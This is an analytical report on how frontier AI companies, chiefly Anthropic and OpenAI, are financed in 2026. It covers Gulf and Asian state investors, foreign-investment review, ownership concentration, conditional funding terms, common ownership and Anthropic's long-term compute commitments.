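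The distinction accurately describes what a passive shareholder can do with its shares, but it is less convincing given the rest of the investor's portfolio. MGX also backs rival AI developers and the data centres that supply them, and it can use profits from its Anthropic stake to pay for more of both. Anthropic's success could therefore help finance other companies' construction in the Gulf, even though Anthropic refuses to build there itself.

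Amodei himself raised another objection, writing that the "implicit promise of investing in future rounds" could give investors "some soft power". He worried that Anthropic might have to agree to other things to get the largest possible sums. An investor can have this influence without making threats, because executives who expect to need its money next year may avoid offending it now.

The power this gives an investor depends on how much it would cost to replace the money. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion wants $8 billion from a state fund. If other investors would supply the same amount at a valuation 5% lower, losing the fund would cost existing shareholders about $0.4 billion in extra dilution. They would have little reason to make a concession that cost them more than that. If nobody else would invest, the company would go without the $8 billion, so it might concede far more to keep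 the fund.

By this measure, state funds' leverage over Anthropic has probably fallen since the memo. Anthropic raised about $117 billion from its November share sales, roughly 26 times the $4.5 billion that GIC had invested, and it can now sell more shares to the public. OpenAI was still private in November 2026 and was seeking new money from a small group, so it would have found the UAE funds harder to replace.

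### What American foreign-investment review covers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases for threats to national security. It can impose conditions on a deal, and the president can block one or order the investor to sell. Under the rules, an investor's rights matter more than the amount it pays.

CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. An investor with 10% of the votes or less generally falls outside this part of the rules, as long as it holds the shares solely as a passive investment. Since 2020, the committee has also been able to review smaller investments in businesses that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Frontier AI companies probably qualify on at least one of these grounds, since many users give chatbots medical and financial details.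 In such a business, any one of these rights can bring a non-controlling investment under review:

- a seat on the board, an observer's place there, or the right to nominate someone to either
- access to important technical information that is not public
- involvement in substantive decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting shares

Ordinary financial reports do not count as technical information, so a fund could invest $5 billion in an AI company and receive its quarterly accounts without facing review. A much smaller investor would face review if it had a board observer. A foreign investor can also avoid review by investing through an American-managed fund, provided that it controls neither the fund nor the fund's decisions and gets no access to technical information.

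An investor that is at least 49% owned by a foreign government must notify CFIUS before acquiring 25% or more of the votes in one of these sensitive businesses. At Anthropic, where Class A shares carry 49.9% of general votes, a state fund would need about half of all Class A shares to reach 25%. GIC's stake is far smaller, at about 1%. Some smaller deals involving technology that needs an export licence also require notification.

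CFIUS can act after a deal has closed. In 2023, Bloomberg reported that the American government had forced a venture fund belonging to Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, to sell its shares in Rain AI, a chip start-up that Altman had also backed. Most reviews are confidential, so outsiders seldom know whether CFIUS examined an investment or attached conditions to it.

American policy has moved towards the distinction Amodei drew. A presidential memorandum of February 2025 welcomed passive investment from all foreign investors, meaning stakes without control, governance rights, managerial influence or access to non-public technology. CFIUS rules do not treat the hope of later investment as an investor right, so the soft power Amodei described can escape review. Data centres abroad fall mainly under export controls, because the government can refuse a licence for the chips.

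### Governments that back their own AI companies

Chinese state investors more often fund AI companies at home, and they do so openly as industrial policy. In March 2025, the model developer Zhipu raised about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. It planned to use the Hangzhou money partly to serve businesses in the region. That January, China also created a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). GIC's investment in Anthropic alone is about 18 times Zhipu's three-city total, though the Chinese figures are old for such a fast-moving industry.

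A small Chinese state holding can give a state more power than a larger Gulf holding in a US company. In 2021, a state-backed company bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which develops the Doubao AI models and owns TikTok's Chinese counterpart. The state-backed company also gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. GIC owns a similar percentage of Anthropic, but since the listing it has had no practical way to elect a director against the founders' wishes.

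Foreign state investors have also funded Chinese developers. The Financial Times reported that Aramco's venture fund joined a Zhipu funding round in 2024. Saudi state companies have so far put money into both American and Chinese AI, which makes it harder to assume that a Gulf investor reliably sides with either country.

The closest American precedent for a government stake is in chips. In August 2025, the government agreed to buy 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had awarded but not yet paid. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. But it received a warrant for another 5%, which it can use only if Intel's share of its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%. The warrant makes selling that business more expensive for other shareholders, which gives the government some influence over strategy even though it is a largely passive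 holder.

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in an April 2026 policy paper. The fund would give every American a stake in the growth AI produces, but the proposal left open how the government and AI companies would pay for it. Depending on who votes its shares, such a fund could share the economic rights widely without changing who holds the voting rights, or it could make the state a powerful shareholder.

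### Documented influence and feared influence

State investors have made large gains, and some governments have obtained AI infrastructure. MGX's investment in OpenAI may have helped Abu Dhabi get a data centre, but the timing alone cannot establish this. MGX invested in October 2024 and joined Stargate in January 2025, and Abu Dhabi got its own site that May. Other factors could also have contributed, since OpenAI wanted more computing power and cheap energy, and the American government was negotiating chip exports with the UAE.

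The UAE has other reasons to seek closer ties with American technology firms. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* that the country's delegation was trying to deepen those ties when Anthropic listed. Chong reported that GIC, too, describes its partnership with Anthropic as extending beyond financial backing. That could mean something as ordinary as using Claude, but the relationship is broader than the "purely financial" one Amodei wanted with Gulf investors.

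Some of the clearest influence has been American influence over the UAE, rather than the reverse. Under American pressure, the Emirati company G42 agreed to phase out Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. The UAE needed American chips, and the US government controlled the export licences.

There is much weaker evidence that a state fund has changed an AI company's research, model releases or safety decisions. Rijo's inventory of the contracts attached to Anthropic's prospectus includes no financing agreement with a state fund. That makes a large formal concession to a state fund less likely, but companies can leave out agreements they consider immaterial, and an unspoken understanding would not appear in a contract.

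Amodei's memo is the best evidence for the fear, because he was writing to his own staff and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the risk. But he wrote it before the investments, so it cannot show whether what he feared happened. A change in Anthropic's opposition to large training clusters in the Gulf would be stronger evidence, particularly if it came shortly before or after a new investment from the region.

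## What a small number of large investors can demand

Investors can ask more of a company that has few other places to raise money. How concentrated a company's investors are depends on whether one measures ownership, votes or new money, and the three can differ widely within one company. Ownership is concentrated if a few holders own most of the company's value, votes if a few holders decide its elections, and new money if a few investors supply most of a funding round.

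### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

The index is close to 0 when very many holders each own a little, and reaches 10,000 when one holder owns everything. Squaring each holder's percentage gives large holders extra weight, so one holder with 20% adds 400 points, while twenty holders with 1% each add 20 in total. American competition authorities apply the index to companies' shares of a market, and under their 2023 guidelines a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. There is no agreed threshold for the ownership of a single company.

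In October 2025, Microsoft's 27% of OpenAI added 729 points and the OpenAI Foundation's 26% added 676, which makes 1,405. The table repeats the calculation for other cases, counting only the largest holders:

| What the index measures | Largest holders | Points they add |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ownership, October 2025 | Microsoft 27%, OpenAI Foundation 26% | 1,405 |
| New money in OpenAI's $122 billion round, early 2026 | Amazon 41%, Nvidia and SoftBank about 25% each | about 2,890 |
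| The right to appoint OpenAI's directors | OpenAI Foundation 100% | 10,000 |
| Anthropic's ownership, November 2026 | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4% | about 393 |
| Anthropic's general votes, November 2026 | Founders 50.1% | about 2,510 |

The result depends on which shareholders are grouped as one holder. Anthropic's seven founders add 161 points to its ownership index if they are grouped, but only about 23 if they are counted separately.

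OpenAI's ownership became less concentrated in 2026, even though three firms supplied 90% of the money in its largest round. At the end of 2025, when SoftBank held 11%, the squared percentage stakes of the three largest holders summed to about 1,526. After the round, the sum was about 1,182, based on estimates of 23% for Microsoft and 22% for the Foundation, and on SoftBank's own figure of 13% for its stake. SoftBank's stake grew, but the new shares diluted the two largest holders. Judging by ownership figures alone, large investors would therefore seem to have mattered less to OpenAI at the time it relied on them most.

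When applied to votes, the index understates a majority holder's power. Anthropic's founders contribute about a quarter of the possible 10,000 points, yet they win every general vote on which they agree. Two shareholders with 50% each would produce a higher score, 5,000, although neither could pass anything alone. The Banzhaf index, which counts how often a holder's vote can change the result, measures this power better and would give the founders 100%. Neither index accounts for vetoes, supply contracts or an investor's ability to refuse to fund the next round.

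### A few companies take most of the money

This money also goes to only a few companies. Crunchbase, which tracks start-up funding, counted about $300 billion of venture investment worldwide in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI ($122 billion), Anthropic ($30 billion) and xAI ($20 billion) received about 57% of it.

These totals include money that investors have promised but not yet paid. At the end of March, OpenAI had yet to receive at least $55 billion of its round, including $35 billion from Amazon and $20 billion from SoftBank. Excluding that $55 billion from both the three companies' figure and the total lowers their share to about 48%. The quarter was also unusual because it included OpenAI's $122 billion round, and OpenAI does not raise that much every year.

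Large investors and frontier AI companies are both scarce, so bargaining power can shift between them. An investor who wants a large stake in frontier AI has only a handful of companies to choose from, and OpenAI used this to make its own demands during a 2024 funding round. According to a Reuters report cited in Intelligize's *5 Questions Raised by OpenAI’s For-Profit Shift*, it asked investors not to fund five competitors, including xAI. Abu Dhabi's MGX joined that round but later backed xAI as well.

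### How investors make money conditional

An investor can pay in stages, take an option to buy more shares later, or reserve the right to get its money back. Paying in stages limits what the investor can lose. Suppose a project has a 40% chance of failing completely within a year. An investor who pays $10 billion at the start has an expected loss of $4 billion from such a failure. One who pays half at the start and half after a year, if the project survives, has an expected loss of $2 billion. The company bears the remaining risk, because it may have to plan before it knows whether the second half will arrive.

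OpenAI's large investments since 2024 used several of these methods:

| Investment | What had to happen | By when | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.6 billion convertible round, October 2024 | OpenAI changes to a for-profit structure, or investors can ask for their money back | Within two years | OpenAI restructured in October 2025 |
| Up to $40 billion from SoftBank and partners, March 2025 | OpenAI recapitalises, or the second payment falls from $30 billion to $10 billion | End of 2025, or early 2026 in some circumstances | SoftBank finished paying on 26 December 2025 |
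| Last $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion, February 2026 | OpenAI lists its shares or meets an undisclosed milestone, unless Amazon chooses to pay sooner | End of 2028 | Amazon had paid everything by 31 July 2026, without a listing |
| $30 billion from SoftBank, February 2026 | Only customary closing conditions | Three equal payments in April, July and October 2026 | SoftBank finished paying in October |

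Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reported that the round included a right to a refund. ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* reported that only some investors had such terms, and that these investors could also renegotiate. Thrive Capital, the venture firm that led the round, could invest another $1 billion at the same valuation if OpenAI reached an undisclosed revenue goal.

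Thrive's option tied funding to sales more directly than any other known term of these deals, but it gave OpenAI a fairly weak reason to chase revenue. If sales rose enough to meet the goal, OpenAI's shares would probably be worth more, yet Thrive could still buy them at the old price.

Accounts of the 2024 funding round differ on how much OpenAI had to change. heise online's *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co* described the condition for the funding as OpenAI abandoning its non-profit status. A year later, OpenAI removed its profit caps but left the non-profit in control.

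SoftBank's narrower condition, set out in its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), was that OpenAI complete "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall". The waterfall is the set of rules on who gets paid, in what order and up to what limit. The condition did not mention control, so OpenAI could accept the attorneys general's demand that the non-profit stay in charge and still collect SoftBank's money.

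The condition put $20 billion at risk, half the planned investment. SoftBank and its partners paid the first $10 billion in April 2025 and would have owed another $10 billion even if the recapitalisation had failed. They eventually paid $41 billion in total, slightly more than planned, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

These terms are good evidence that investors wanted the caps gone, but weaker evidence that investors forced the change, because OpenAI was already planning a for-profit structure when it signed the 2024 terms. SoftBank's deadline may have mattered more in OpenAI's dealings with the attorneys general, because OpenAI could point to a specific sum it would lose if they took too long.

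### What triggered Amazon's $35 billion

Before Amazon announced its investment, *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* (Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes) reported that the milestone could be AGI. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the American securities regulator, refers only to "specified milestones", and Amazon blacked out their definition in the attached contract.

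Sam Altman said at the time that OpenAI was "not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". GeekWire took this as a sign that the milestone was not AGI. But Altman's statement doesn't rule out a payment that falls due at AGI, because he was talking about deals that end at that point.

PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports that Amazon paid $15 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $13.7 billion in the second and the remaining $21.3 billion in July. Amazon did not explain the timing. Under the contract, published as Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), Amazon had to buy all the remaining shares within five business days if the milestone was met. It bought only some of them in the second quarter, so it was probably using its right to buy early. But it could also have made a partial purchase because the milestone had been met and regulators had not yet approved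 the rest.

Amazon had a financial reason to buy early, because the contract fixed the price at about $688 a share. The condition imposed on OpenAI therefore also worked as a valuable option for Amazon. OpenAI sought a valuation of $1.25 trillion that autumn, up from $852 billion after the spring round. At the higher valuation, shares that cost Amazon $35 billion would be worth roughly $50 billion.

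Amazon would not have had to pay the $35 billion if OpenAI had agreed to sell itself or entered bankruptcy, or if either company had validly terminated their main collaboration agreement. The money therefore depended on the commercial relationship as well as on OpenAI's progress. Now that Amazon has paid, it can no longer use the money as leverage.

### OpenAI's autumn 2026 round

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 without setting a date, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). In August, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would be a public company in 2027. Altman said in September that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public". OpenAI therefore needed private investors to fund it until the listing, and asked them for $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4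 trillion.

Some of them objected to the valuation, and by 22 October OpenAI had cut it to $1.25 trillion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). AI stocks then fell sharply, and some investors reduced their commitments. On 30 October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had lowered its fundraising target to about $20 billion. A week later, OpenAI had received $11 billion. The round was still incomplete on 1 December, when *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the company now expected to list in the first half of 2027.

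The lower price cost existing shareholders little. If both valuations exclude the new money, $30 billion would have bought 2.1% of OpenAI at $1.4 trillion and 2.3% at $1.25 trillion. CNBC described the $1.25 trillion as excluding the new money, but HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) relays the Financial Times's view that it included it. A bigger problem was that, by early November, OpenAI had received $19 billion less than it had first sought.

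Investors had bargaining power partly because they could buy shares in Anthropic instead. According to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026), OpenAI wanted to finish its round before Anthropic listed, since the two companies draw on similar investors. OpenAI's delay in listing also strengthened investors' position, though they do not appear to have caused the delay. Altman had ruled out an immediate listing before investors pushed the price down.

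The known results of this bargaining were a lower price and a smaller round. Press accounts do not describe investors demanding board seats or a say over research. The largest backers, from the United Arab Emirates, would also give OpenAI an option to lease computing capacity there, which could help OpenAI as much as the backers. OpenAI responded to the shortfall by looking for more investors, including wealthy individuals, which could slightly reduce its dependence on the large ones.

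### When one investor owns part of several rivals

Several investors hold stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which economists call common ownership. Amazon did this on the largest scale. In the second quarter of 2026, it put $13.7 billion into OpenAI and $10 billion into Anthropic. The Anthropic figure comes from Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026).

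| Investor | In OpenAI | In Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion for about 5.9% | About 14.5% |
| Microsoft | About 23% (calculated) | $5 billion announced in 2025, and $1 billion at the listing |
| Nvidia | $30 billion announced in February 2026 | $10 billion at the listing |
| MGX | Joined the 2024 round | Co-led the February 2026 round |
| Altimeter Capital | Joined the 2024 round | Co-led the May 2026 round |

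In theory, overlapping ownership weakens competition because an investor who owns part of two rivals cares about their combined profit. Suppose a price cut would raise one company's profit by $100 million and lower its rival's by $120 million. An investor with 10% of only the first company would gain $10 million from the cut, but an investor with 10% of each would lose $2 million overall and prefer that it not happen.

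Amazon owns 14.5% of Anthropic and only 5.9% of OpenAI, so on ownership alone it has a reason to favour Anthropic over OpenAI. If OpenAI took $1 of profit from Anthropic, Amazon's share of the two companies' profits would fall by almost 9 cents. It would rise by the same amount if Anthropic took $1 of profit from OpenAI.

Economists disagree about whether companies compete less when they share investors. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, estimated that overlapping ownership raised fares on the average US airline route by 3% to 7%. Their measure combined investors' stakes with each airline's share of passengers on a route. Critics objected that passenger shares and fares affect each other, so the measure can be correlated with fares even if ownership has no effect.

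Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) studied the same industry in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* and traced the link between common ownership and fares to airlines' shares of passengers, not to investors' stakes. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) found in *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry* that cereal prices were more consistent with companies maximising their own profit than with companies serving shared owners.

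Even if the airline estimate is right, it may not apply to AI. The airlines' shared owners were mostly large asset managers that could vote in each company. Amazon has no votes at Anthropic, and the OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. A shared owner would have to influence the companies through informal pressure or its decisions about whether to invest more. The companies were still competing on price in July 2026, when OpenAI cut the prices of two models the day before Amazon disclosed that it had paid in full. That is a single case, and prices might have fallen further without a shared owner.

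Safety advocates might welcome weaker competition if it slowed a race to release models before testing them properly. An investor with stakes in every leading laboratory would lose money if an accident at one of them led to rules or a loss of trust that hurt them all. That investor would also pay for some of the research the laboratories duplicate.

But the largest shared owners are also suppliers, so a race increases their sales. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each spend an extra $10 billion on computing to keep up with each other, and neither gains any revenue from it. Amazon would bear about $2 billion of the lost profit through its stakes. If it sold a quarter of the computing at a 40% margin, it would earn that $2 billion back. If it sold more than a quarter, it would profit from the race. A financial investor such as Altimeter, which sells no computing, has a clearer interest in restraint.

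Overlap also creates a risk of leaks. A large private investor may see a company's sales forecasts, spending plans and product schedules, all useful to a rival. The investor could pass on this information carelessly, or reveal it by asking one company why it has not matched the other's plans. American competition law generally bars the same person from sitting on the boards of two competing companies, but an investor can learn a lot without a board seat. Leaks could speed up a race if a company learns that its rival is close behind, or slow it if each company has been overestimating the other.

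### A few patient backers or many small ones

A large shareholder has a reason to watch a company closely. If a $1 trillion company loses a tenth of its value, a holder of 10% loses $10 billion, enough to justify paying experts to judge whether the company is taking foolish risks. Someone with $10,000 of shares would lose $1,000 and has little reason to read the prospectus. A private company can also explain to a few backers, in confidence, why it wants to delay a model, whereas a listed company generally has to tell all investors at once.

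The main argument for having many small backers is that a company can lose any one of them without much harm. If Amazon had withdrawn from OpenAI's spring round, OpenAI would have lost 41% of the money, compared with 0.01% if one of ten thousand equal investors had withdrawn. Listing on a stock exchange opens a company to small investors and also requires it to publish its accounts. Brad Gerstner, who runs Altimeter, argued after the 2024 round that AI companies owed the public this transparency, and that it was "critically important" for ordinary investors to share in the gains.

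Staying private gives a company only limited protection from a falling stock market. In October 2026, for example, lower public share prices led some of OpenAI's private backers to reduce their commitments. A few large backers help a company get through such a fall only if they are willing and able to keep funding it.

Altman called SoftBank "the perfect long-term partner" in SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). SoftBank met all three of its payment dates that year, but partly with borrowed money. In September it sold $11.1 billion of high-yield bonds, the riskier kind of company debt, to help pay for its OpenAI shares. This was the largest corporate high-yield bond sale on record, according to Newtalk's *軟銀完成對OpenAI的300億美元投資 累計持股達13%* (2026).

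SoftBank's policy is to keep its net debt below 25% of the value of its holdings in normal times, and below 35% even in an emergency. If its debt were at the 25% limit, a 29% fall in the value of those holdings would push the ratio past 35%. SoftBank might then have to sell assets or press OpenAI to go public early.

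## How spending commitments create a need for revenue

Investors such as SoftBank have debts to pay, and frontier AI companies have large spending commitments. By 10 November 2026, Anthropic had promised to pay suppliers and landlords $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

Commitments to pay for computing create a stronger need for revenue than shareholders' hopes do. An unpaid supplier can sue, and may stop providing computers. Shareholders disappointed by slow growth can sell their shares, or vote against the directors if those shares carry votes.

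Suppose a company has revenue of 100 and spends 60 on computing. If it rents computers only when customers use them, a 30% fall in sales cuts the computing bill to 42 and leaves 28 after that bill is paid. If it has committed to paying 60 regardless of sales, the same fall leaves 10, and a 50% fall causes a loss of 10.

A fixed bill also makes growth more profitable. If a company with sales of 100 and a computing bill of 60 doubles its sales, and its reserved computers can handle the extra work, it keeps 140. It would keep 80 if the bill doubled too. Managers therefore want more sales both to avoid a shortfall and because each extra sale is almost all profit.

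### The cash condition

A company can report losses for years and survive, provided that it has cash when its bills fall due. Over any period, it must satisfy this condition:

*C* + *K* + *R* − *F* ≥ *P* + *O*

- *C* is the cash, and investments it can quickly turn into cash, that the company holds at the start.
- *K* is new capital from selling shares or borrowing.
- *R* is the revenue it collects from customers.
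- *F* is the part of that revenue that cloud marketplaces keep as fees.
- *P* is the committed payments that fall due in the period.
- *O* is every other cost it pays in cash, such as salaries.

If a funding round brings in $10 billion less than planned, *K* falls by $10 billion, and the company must use its reserves, cut other costs or find $10 billion more revenue after fees. If growth slows, *R* falls below the plan but *P* stays the same, because the company has already reserved its computers. Anthropic typically reserves them 12 to 18 months ahead.

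Companies that grow slowly are also more likely to fail to raise money, because investors are paying for growth. In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion, much lower than investors had believed. AI stocks fell on the news. OpenAI was trying to raise money at the time.

Some of Anthropic's funding is contractually tied to its revenue. In March 2026, Google agreed to provide up to $20 billion more on request, but it can defer part of the money if Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months misses set targets. Zinner reports that Anthropic has exceeded such targets in the past. Google's $10 billion share purchase at the listing probably left about $10 billion available.

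### What Anthropic owes, and when

Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, an average of about $16.5 billion a year. It must also pay Amazon at least $110.0 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, spreads the Amazon minimum evenly to get about $11.0 billion a year. Together, the two minimums come to $27.5 billion a year, about 41% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion. Microsoft's minimum adds about $7 billion a year, which raises the share to about half.

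These bills look easier to pay when compared with annualised revenue than with the revenue Anthropic has already earned. It earned about $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, and $27.5 billion is 78% of that. But its revenue was still rising, and Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates that annualised revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October.

Real payments are also uneven. The November filing gives the amounts due in the first year and by the end of 2030, from which the yearly averages follow:

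| Period | Committed payments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | about $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | about $30 billion |

The bill is therefore heaviest in the late 2020s. The later average will probably rise as Anthropic signs new contracts.

The cash condition shows how much revenue these payments require. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments (*C*), and its November share sales brought in about $117 billion (*K*). Sacra's figures for the third quarter imply that marketplace fees and other cash costs (*F* + *O*) came to about $4.5 billion, or $18 billion a year. The table shows the average revenue Anthropic would need from October 2026 to the end of 2030, assuming that it signs no new contracts and raises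 no more money:

| Assumption | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic uses its cash and the money from the listing | $66 billion |
| The same, with fees and other costs twice as high | $84 billion |
| Anthropic uses its cash but had raised nothing at the listing | $93 billion |
| Anthropic pays every bill from revenue and keeps its cash | $124 billion |

The listing reduced the revenue Anthropic needs by about $27 billion a year, to slightly less than it was already earning. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate, it would just cover existing commitments through 2030 and leave almost no cash. If revenue fell by a fifth and stayed there, Anthropic would run short by about $49 billion.

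Anthropic's own warning, in its October prospectus, is stronger: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The warning may overstate the need for revenue, because companies write risk warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, and this one came before Anthropic received the money from its listing. But the table probably understates the need, because a growing company will hire more people and reserve more computers.

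### Why the published totals differ

News reports in October put Anthropic's total spending commitments at between $417 billion and about $800 billion. The totals covered different things, and Anthropic had left the overall total blank in its first public filing.

*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) describes the $417 billion as future leases for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as deals that start in 2026 or 2027 and last one to 20 years. Forlini dates the deals to 31 December 2025, but Anthropic's commitments were far smaller then, so Anthropic probably signed them later.

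| Total | Given by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Hoffman and colleagues, Forlini | Deals starting in 2026 or 2027 |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini | The same deals, plus an estimate for Google-designed chips in 2028 to 2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | At least $475 billion of cloud computing, plus chip leases |
| Roughly $800 billion | Mowshowitz | All computing commitments, estimated from the October filing |
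| $895.4 billion | Rijo | Purchase commitments and leases in the filing of 2 November |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | The same measure on 10 November |

Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) breaks the October figures down further. At the end of June, Anthropic had $265.6 billion of fixed or minimum purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases that had not started. Agreements after June added about $245 billion. These sum to $832 billion, close to Mowshowitz's estimate, but the total is approximate because the filing's categories overlap.

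The commitments grew very quickly. Six months earlier, Anthropic had $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not started.

Anthropic might pay more than the $900.9 billion. In its filing, it separately estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for the Google-designed chips, but left this out of the table of commitments because the price and amount depend on how many chips arrive and how Anthropic uses them.

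### Which payments Anthropic could avoid

Anthropic can end its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the problem. It can also cancel any part of the Microsoft agreement for which Microsoft has not delivered the computers.

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are much easier to leave. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion by 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything. According to Zinner, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Canceling would save Anthropic about $37 billion a year, more than its average yearly minimum for Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. But SpaceX, which can also cancel, has a competing AI business that could use the computers.

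Anthropic can delay some spending by reserving buildings early and ordering the chips later. It can also postpone chip rent by paying Broadcom in notes, a form of debt. Rijo found that the interest rate on these notes rises from 9% to 13% during what the contract calls a breach period, so borrowing becomes more expensive when Anthropic is already in difficulty.

Where a contract allows it, Anthropic could resell computing capacity it does not need. But it would be most likely to do so when demand for AI was weak, and other companies might also be selling. If it paid $100 million for capacity and resold it for $60 million, it would still lose $40 million.

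Anthropic's spending commitments are much harder to get out of than its customers' contracts. About 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage fees, and Kahn notes that many contracts let customers use less or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than a fifth of the $70.7 billion it owed over the following year.

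To reduce this mismatch, Anthropic offers business customers lower prices if they commit to minimum spending over several years. Its contracted revenue rose by $3.0 billion in the third quarter. But competition has also led Anthropic to cut prices, which it estimates lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

Committing to too little computing can also be expensive. Anthropic's computing bill rose by 77% in the third quarter, largely because of costly short-term contracts, while its revenue rose by 47%. As a result, the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss in the third.

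### Debt held by data-centre partners

Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Its partners build or buy most of what it uses, often with borrowed money. Lenders make these loans partly because Anthropic has committed to long-term payments. The partners owe the debt and use Anthropic's rent to repay it.

Debt makes it harder for a partner to give Anthropic more time to pay. Suppose a landlord borrows $1 billion at 8% interest to build a data centre. If the rent came six months late, the landlord would have to find $40 million elsewhere to cover the interest, and changing the loan might require the lender's consent.

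One of these partners is the financing vehicle that leases Google's chips to Anthropic. In June 2026, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reported that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for the vehicle in three layers of notes. Broadcom's guarantee on most of the debt protects lenders if Anthropic can't pay, but doesn't cancel what Anthropic owes.

Companies commit to buildings and power for longer than to chips. Anthropic's leases on Broadcom's equipment last five years, whereas some of its power and data-centre contracts last 20. One is a lease on a site in Kentucky with about 401 megawatts of power, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Some of these contracts also require Anthropic to pay a charge that rises each year and to cover fuel costs without a cap. If a charge rose by 3% a year, it would be about 75% higher in the twentieth year than in the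 first.

Anthropic will therefore still be paying for some sites 15 years after its first chip leases end. To cover those payments, it will need revenue from models it has not yet designed, running on future chips.

### How OpenAI compares

The Information reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data-centre commitments. Deutscher sets this beside the company's annualised revenue of $50 billion at the end of September. By this measure, both companies had promised about 13 times their annualised revenue:

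| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | $900.9 billion, from a November filing | More than $665 billion, reported in July |
| Annualised revenue, third quarter | $67.8 billion | About $50 billion, reported |
| Growth in a year | 1,127% | 77% |
| Third-quarter operating result | Loss of $567 million | Not published |
| Cash flow from operations, nine months | $6.6 billion | Not published |
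| Cash and short-term investments, 30 September | $131.9 billion | Not published |

The match is only rough, because OpenAI's revenue figure is net, presumably of payments to partners, while Anthropic's includes the fees that marketplaces keep. OpenAI's commitments may also have changed since July.

Outsiders cannot work out how much revenue OpenAI needs without a schedule of its payments. If its $665 billion in spending commitments came due evenly over ten years, OpenAI would owe $66.5 billion a year, a third more than its annualised revenue. If half came due after 2035, OpenAI would owe much less before then.

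OpenAI has not said how much of its 2026 funding it has spent. It probably depends more on its next funding round than Anthropic does, since it has not yet gone public. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's growth slowed in the first half of 2026 and recovered after it released a new model in June. Its ability to pay long-term bills may therefore depend on how customers receive each new model.

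### What a high valuation adds

Anthropic needs far more revenue to justify its valuation than to pay its bills. If investors eventually value the company at 25 times its annual profit, it would need a profit of $60 billion a year to justify the $1.5 trillion valuation at its listing. If it kept a quarter of its revenue as profit, it would need annual revenue of $240 billion, about 3.5 times the third-quarter rate.

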